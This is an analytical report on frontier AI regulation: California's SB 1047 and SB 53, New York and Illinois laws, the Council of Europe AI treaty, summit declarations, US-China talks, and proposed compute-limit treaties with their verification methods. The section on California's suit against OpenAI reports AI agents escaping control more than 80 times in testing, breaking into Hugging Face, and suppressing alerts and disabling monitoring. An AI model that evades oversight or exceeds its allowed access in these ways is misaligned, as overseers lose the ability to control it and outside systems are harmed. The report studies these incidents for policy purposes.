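State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The table draws on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The penalties come from the law firm Pillsbury (2024) for SB 1047 and from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* for SB 53.

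| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, and specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company follows it | Published, describing the company's approach, which it must then follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No duty |
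| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Cloud companies | Must check whether large customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the developer of a model trained with $1 billion of computing power could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a serious first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

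The most demanding part of SB 1047 was probably its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and the attorney general could have sued those that didn't. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company would not have had to recall a model that others had downloaded.

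### Which companies opposed the bills

Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" to codify what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, three months after promising in Seoul to test their models and withhold any whose risks they could not control. Under SB 1047, a court could have overruled a company's judgement that a model was safe to release. Much of the difference between the bill and the companies' promises was therefore in enforcement.

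The companies gave other reasons. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate such risks. Meta objected that developers who released their models for download would become liable for what others did with them. The objection had some basis, since the bill required developers to consider how others might modify a model.

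Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, and the legislature adopted many of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk of xAI said California should probably pass the bill.

SB 53 faced weaker opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, though it said it would prefer a federal law. It noted that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill but spoke well of it after Newsom signed it.

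### What else changed between the bills

The legislature made SB 53 less burdensome than SB 1047, and the industry objected less, which fits the idea that acceptance depends on how burdensome a law is. But companies' practices had also changed. Only a few developers had published safety frameworks when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a year later most of the leading American ones had. The same text of SB 53 would therefore have required companies to change more in 2024 than it did in 2025.

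The politics had also changed between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency and gave him a basis for signing a narrower bill. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for years, so companies could no longer count on Congress to block them. Newsom had objected in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out large models regardless of how people used them, but SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, so that objection can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

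The changes to SB 53 during 2025 are better evidence about the effect of burdens on companies, because much less else changed in those few months. An earlier draft required independent audits starting in 2030, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature later removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. The committee said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Opponents evidently objected even to audits five years away, although the committee doesn't say whether their concern was the fees or the risk of exposing secrets or receiving a bad result.

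### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in 2026, before the law took effect. The final version drops the ban on release, cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaces a test based on a developer's training spending with California's revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the amended act and California's SB 53 share the same core template. New York still goes further in places, such as by requiring companies to report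 an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and by creating a state office to oversee them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the New York law when Hochul signed it, and called for a federal one. Complying with a second state's law costs a company little extra if it can use the same framework in both states. But the industry was not united. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the law.

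### Audits in Illinois

Illinois followed the same template but included the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. The White House accord of September 2026 has no rules on either.

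Legislators finished the bill in May, and Pritzker signed it five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted the audit requirement. The accord's promise of an outside auditor is also less new than it seemed, because the signatories covered by the Illinois law were already going to need one by 2028. For them, the accord mainly brings the date forward by about a year.

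A regular outside audit is still a significant change for most developers, since many safety frameworks don't provide for even an internal one. But a compliance audit can miss the most important weakness. If a company's framework requires only one short test of a model's hacking skill, an auditor can confirm that the company ran it, even if a better test would have found a serious danger.

The penalty may also be too small to make companies comply. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, a company could save money by skipping the first audit and paying the fine. Damage to its reputation and the higher fines for later violations would concern it more.

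California's legislators have also considered who should audit AI. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. As introduced, it would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given companies a reason to seek outside checks voluntarily, but also to prefer a lenient certifier.

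### How the laws use compute and revenue

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes a gap in the proposed federal reporting rule. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, and only they face SB 53's fines.

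A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a framework. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would have none of these duties.

SB 1047 combined the same compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. On chips that average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The bill would have covered a model trained at $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $139 million, but not one trained at $1 per chip-hour, for $69 million. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted models just as capable as those it had covered. SB 53's revenue test avoids this problem, but it can exempt a well-funded developer with few sales from the main duties.

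Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's main duties apply to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also says that no current model comes near the compute threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 contradicts this.

SB 53, unlike the EU's AI Act, doesn't require developers to report their training compute to anyone. Each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. California officials have to investigate if they suspect that a developer has undercounted, and they don't receive figures that would show how quickly training runs are growing.

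### Early evidence of compliance

By December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, all five companies that Brookings names had published safety frameworks. Nearly all of the best-known covered developers have therefore published one, but the law caused little of this. Its main effect on them is to make it an offence to break their own framework.

A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models. The law therefore holds companies to their current promises and may make them more reluctant to add demanding ones.

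In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach. It claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It considered the safeguards necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

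Under SB 53, the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised can become a legal defence. SB 1047 would have made this defence harder to use by requiring companies to state their rules objectively.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes but not SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 onward), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

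The state claims that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 would cover such a breach if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

SB 53's reporting duty fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack harmed computers. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in October might come closer to that definition. Agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California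 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading statement. An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

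OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so the power to demand documents has not yet given officials a full account.

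## The Council of Europe AI treaty and summit declarations

Governments cannot enforce their AI commitments to one another the way California can sue a developer that breaks its laws. The most formal of these commitments is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human-rights treaty. Governments have also issued declarations at four summits since 2023, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks.

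### What the treaty requires

The treaty concerns the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whatever the size or capability of the model. Most of the duties in the Council of Europe's official text are to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state whose laws are already adequate doesn't have to pass new ones.

The treaty's principles are broad and include human dignity, equality, privacy and accountability, but its duties on remedies are more specific. If a welfare office stops a man's benefits because its AI software flagged him for fraud, the state must ensure that the system is documented, that he can get enough information to contest the decision, and that he can complain to a competent authority. Parties must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

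Each party must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI, and must consider whether to ban uses that it thinks incompatible with human rights. These measures must "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. The treaty doesn't specify who should do the testing or what they should look for, so a state can let developers test their own systems rather than require outside testing.

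The treaty doesn't require anyone to report training compute either, and it contains no compute threshold. Its closest provision requires governments to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI developments that may significantly affect human rights, including risks identified in research or in the private sector.

### Exemptions and the choice on private companies

The treaty does not cover national defence. The European Commission's proposal for ratification, as reproduced by EU Monitor, attributes this exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute. Parties don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law.

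The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. This exemption probably matters most for frontier developers, who may train and test a model for months before releasing it. A test that went wrong, like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, might still fall under the treaty if it exposed people's private data. No party has yet had to decide such a case.

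The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change it at any time.

The Dutch government's register contains only three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. If a Norwegian bank used AI to refuse someone a loan, the treaty's rules on remedies would cover the decision, whereas a customer in Ukraine would depend on whatever measures the government adopted.

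The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to be less effective because of exemptions for most private-sector activity. "Exemptions" is slightly too strong, since a state can't simply ignore companies, but a government that chose very weak measures would face little more than criticism.

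### The ratification record

Ten of the 21 signatories signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and the pace has since slowed.

| Period | New signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States | 10 |
| Rest of 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay | 18 |
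| January to October 2026 | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | 21 |

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial meeting in Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). None of the 20 states that signed had ratified it by late October, and there was no sign of another ratification by early December. The treaty still needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

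Fifteen of the organisation's 46 members (33%) have signed. That figure understates support, because 27 members are EU states, and none of them has signed separately from the EU. Of the other 19 members, 15 (79%) have signed, and only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. If EU states continue to leave the treaty to the EU, the three ratifications needed from members will have to come from these 19.

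### Why ratification cost the EU little

The EU could ratify the treaty without writing new rules for companies because it already had the AI Act. Once the treaty is in force, the EU will be slightly less free to repeal the Act, because it would then need another way to meet its treaty obligations.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may be able to ratify almost as easily. They belong to the European Economic Area, where much of EU law applies and the AI Act is meant to apply too. All three have signed the treaty and are members of the Council of Europe, so they could supply the three ratifications that must come from members. One more from any other signatory would then be enough. If ease is what leads governments to ratify, these three should be among the next.

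### Expressive law or ordinary delay

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It is hard law because a treaty is a binding legal form, and expressive because its main effect so far has been to show what governments support. A government that signs can claim to back the first binding treaty on AI without having to change much at home, because of the treaty's broad wording and the lack of ratification. Jimoh thinks the signatures still matter because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending.

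Portfolio also describes a procedural reason for the delay. A minister can sign in a few minutes, but ratification can require a parliamentary vote, talks between ministries, a legal review and new laws. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, whose recommendations could over time become shared expectations about how to regulate AI. A government might not want to be held to those expectations while its competitors are not.

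The EU's record supports the more ordinary explanation, that ratification is slow. The EU already had the necessary law and still took 20 months to ratify the treaty, so a state that has to draft new laws could easily need longer.

The Council of Europe's older convention against human trafficking provides a rough comparison. It opened for signature in May 2005, needed ten ratifications, eight of them from member states, and came into force in February 2008, after nearly 33 months (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications of Treaty 197*, 2017). The AI treaty would have to come into force by late May 2027 to match that, so it isn't late yet by that standard.

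The AI treaty looks worse on ratifications. Council of Europe treaties usually come into force about three months after the last ratification they need, so the trafficking convention probably had its required ten by October 2007, 29 months after it opened. The AI treaty had one after 27 months. However, EU states could ratify the trafficking convention individually, so it had many more likely parties. At least eight of about 46 Council of Europe members had ratified it by October 2007. The same rate among the 19 members outside the EU would produce three or four ratifications of the AI treaty by February 2027, but so far none of them has ratified it. The AI treaty is therefore behind, though a few ratifications over the winter would close the gap, and a single comparison is weak evidence.

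Ordinary delay is probably enough to explain most of the European record so far. Jimoh's account fits the United States better. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but President Trump has since declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The government no longer holds the position it took by signing. In other countries, a government would show serious intent most clearly by bringing a ratification bill to its parliament.

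### Four summits and their declarations

Summit declarations need no ratification, so a government can endorse one the day it is issued. The table compares the texts from the four summits. The most important text from Seoul is the ministers' statement. A smaller group of leaders, from ten countries and the EU, issued a separate declaration there.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Notable absences | Most specific content |
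|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the countries attending | A shared agenda for studying risks, and further summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on thresholds at which the risks of advanced models would be severe |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom | Shared priorities, such as wide access to AI and sustainability |
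| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | No leading AI power | A set of voluntary initiatives |

The Seoul ministers came closest to making a verifiable commitment. They intended to work on the thresholds with companies and others before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The companies that signed pledges at Seoul had the same deadline for their safety frameworks, and more than half published one.

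China took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. Britain said it refused to sign in Paris because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

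The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi while the texts became less specific. The summits also grew, and the later hosts wanted a broader group, so the increase is not clear evidence that governments sign whatever demands least of them. The refusals in Paris also fit that explanation poorly, because the Paris statement required almost nothing of anyone and Britain said it objected partly because the text was too vague.

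The Trump administration refused to endorse the Paris declaration but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later, although its delegation told the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI. Neither declaration was binding, so the burden of endorsing them differed very little, and wording and politics probably mattered more to the administration's decisions.

None of the declarations set up a way to check whether governments acted on them. The summits' most useful products, such as the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley, came from agreements made alongside the declarations.

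### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Diplomats and officials from the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September talks and that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI emergencies.

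The White House announced the dialogue after a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping later that month. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether such a dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide and answered that the United Nations should be the main channel. The two governments therefore agree on holding talks but not on what the talks should lead to.

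On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He also expected the two to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account of the channel's aims.

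Exchanging practices is a much smaller step than exchanging models or results. Neither government has promised to test anything, or to let the other see how a model performed. The warning channel could be more valuable and costs little to run, but it depends on whether a government learns of an incident and is willing to admit it. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would have to find out, accept that the agents were responsible, and tell a rival government.

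Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later only of "major" military operations. The first version would cover software that picks a target for a single drone, while the second might not. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, so no text settles which version the presidents meant. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing a narrower agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

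In its summary of the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

United Daily News reported in November that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. In early December it was still unclear whether that round had taken place. A delay would miss the American timetable but not the one United Daily News reported, which ran until the end of the year. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

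## Proposed treaties on training compute

No state has joined a treaty that obliges it to report or limit training compute, and by early December 2026 none appeared to have formally proposed one. Existing duties to report compute come from domestic and EU law, and the Council of Europe treaty does not impose any. But researchers have drafted such treaties and worked out in some detail how rival governments could check each other's training runs.

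### How close governments have come

The nearest thing to a government proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The statement doesn't mention compute, though such an institution might one day collect compute figures. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds.

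The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call for frontier AI control that the Dutch government published (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. President Trump rejected international control of AI in a UN speech the day after the call came out, according to The Korea Times' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence,' rejects international oversight* (2026). The American and Chinese announcements of their new dialogue, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), don't mention compute.

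### Two draft agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agreement would set two thresholds for the total FLOP used to train a model. Developers could train models below the lower threshold without approval or monitoring, would be monitored between the two, and could not train models above the upper one. If the thresholds were 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a university could freely train a model with 10^21 FLOP, a company using 10^23 would face monitoring, and nobody could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run of about 3.3 × 10^24.

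The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The draft also restricts research into AI algorithms, since better algorithms would undermine a compute limit.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes that the countries that can manufacture advanced chips, together with the United States and China, negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Chip holders would report their AI computation to the national authority and to the agency. Later, the hardware would send usage figures directly to the agency. The agency and the signatories would agree on limits on computation, which the signatories would then make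 legally binding at home. States that stayed out would lose access to high-end chips, while members could get technical help. Joining would therefore be much more attractive to a country that needs foreign chips than to one that makes its own.

Under Aguirre's plan, a company that exceeded the limit would be breaking its own country's law. The consequences for a government that broke the treaty are less clear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes two approaches in the literature. One relies on sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. In the other, signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop a rival's training by withholding its key. Finke assumes no such keys exist, so his signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations.

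### From a chip count to a checked training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP and one signatory has a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this work could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. A less intrusive method is to send signals to a chip from servers around the world and time its responses, which limit how far it can be from each server and so show its rough location. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could fake the responses.

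Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so any single data centre matters less.

The data centre would then declare what its chips had been doing, a method called compute accounting. In 30 days, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run at the limit of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm that 13 million chip-hours went to permitted work, the remaining 1.4 million could supply only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. If they can confirm only 6 million, the remaining 8.4 million would be more than enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors also have to add up the gaps across sites and months, because five data centres with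 the smaller gap, or one over five months, could reach the limit.

A verifier can confirm a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The verifier picks an interval at random, trains from the first copy with the declared data and code, and checks whether the result closely matches the next copy. Repeating 1% of the run takes about 1% of its compute. However, the verifier needs the model, the data and the code, so it has to work in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

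A simpler check works for chips that supposedly only answer users' questions. Inspectors could connect 128 chips closely to each other but allow only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text, but not the constant updates that groups of chips exchange while training a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

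None of this would reveal a run on chips that inspectors had never counted, or on chips with sabotaged monitoring. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to vouch for what the chip does. An international body would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and test them thoroughly. If a state had tampered with n devices, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

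1 − 0.999^n

The chance that testers examine at least one sabotaged device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them, but under 10% if there are 100. A secret six-month run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,600 chips at the speed above, which gives an 80% chance. The testers would still have to recognise the sabotage.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, groups the possible checks into six layers. Each layer, if complete, would cover both declared and hidden uses of compute, so if one layer failed, the others could still catch a violation. The researchers interviewed 18 experts and limited their analysis to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

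| Layer | How it works | Use with existing hardware | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Some versions are common, but insecure chips may need replacing | States may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | A device reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Some versions could go onto existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
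| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total compute from signs such as power use | Could go into existing data centres | Probably also needs a trusted data centre for repeating work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Needs no new hardware | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Needs no new hardware | Staff may lie successfully |
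| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no new hardware | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that governments could use soonest are therefore the ones whose effectiveness is hardest to predict. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet and nobody has tested them against a determined government.

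Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they surveyed need years of research, although one version of the secure processor could probably be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls such methods "unevenly mature in practice".

Cost estimates are much less detailed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating components so that each bloc supplies its own might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost, though they offer these figures only as an example. On a $30,000 chip, the extra security would then cost $3,000 instead of $1,500. At the higher rate, the total for 20,000 chips would be $60 million, excluding the cost of inspectors and trusted data centres.

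### Why detection matters

Two governments could both want a treaty and still race because neither trusts the other. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. In the table, each state chooses whether to limit its training runs. The numbers in each cell are invented and show how much each state values the outcome, with State A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
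| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best if both restrain (a payoff of 4) and worst if it restrains while the other races (0). Racing yields 3 if the other state restrains and 2 if it races too. If state A thinks state B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that sees a 60% chance of its rival restraining will therefore race, even though it would prefer the treaty to work.

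Now suppose that A detects a breach by B with probability d, early enough to resume its own programme and get 2 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p + 2d(1 − p), and A needs less trust in B:

| Chance of detecting a breach in time | Trust in B that A needs before it restrains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 90% | 17% |

The chance of detection, d, also has to be high enough to deter a state that would rather cheat than cooperate. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 to B instead of 3, and a detected breach leads both states to race, which is worth 2 to B. If B cheats while its partner restrains itself, B's expected payoff is 6(1 − d) + 2d. This is less than the 4 it gets from cooperating if d exceeds 50%. If racing alone is worth 10, for instance because the winner expects lasting military dominance, d must exceed 75%.

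Detecting a treaty violation may be useless if it happens too late for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country that pause frontier development but can advance in secret. As chips improve and multiply during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. If a secret project needs 12 months today, it would need only six once its available compute had doubled, and inspections that take seven months to expose it would then be too late. In one of Gan's examples, the pause can hold for 18.9 months, though that figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast for a real treaty. The model suggests that monitoring that is adequate when a pause begins may become inadequate as the pause continues.

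Gan also finds that a pause can favour the leader. The follower progresses partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably see an American proposal to pause as an attempt to stay ahead.

### Leaving the treaty

Finke surveyed earlier treaties to see how states might end or leave an agreement that limits AI. None of those treaties sets conditions for ending once its purpose has been achieved. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

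| Treaty | How a state can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | After about 14 years, with two years' notice and no reason | Several parties broke its spirit or its terms, and Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | By citing extraordinary events | North Korea left in 2003, but many parties don't recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | By citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
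| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | By citing extraordinary events, with three months' notice | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | After three years, with one year's notice | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

No party has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation while he was Russia's president. States have little reason to withdraw from a treaty if they can violate it without much fear of detection.

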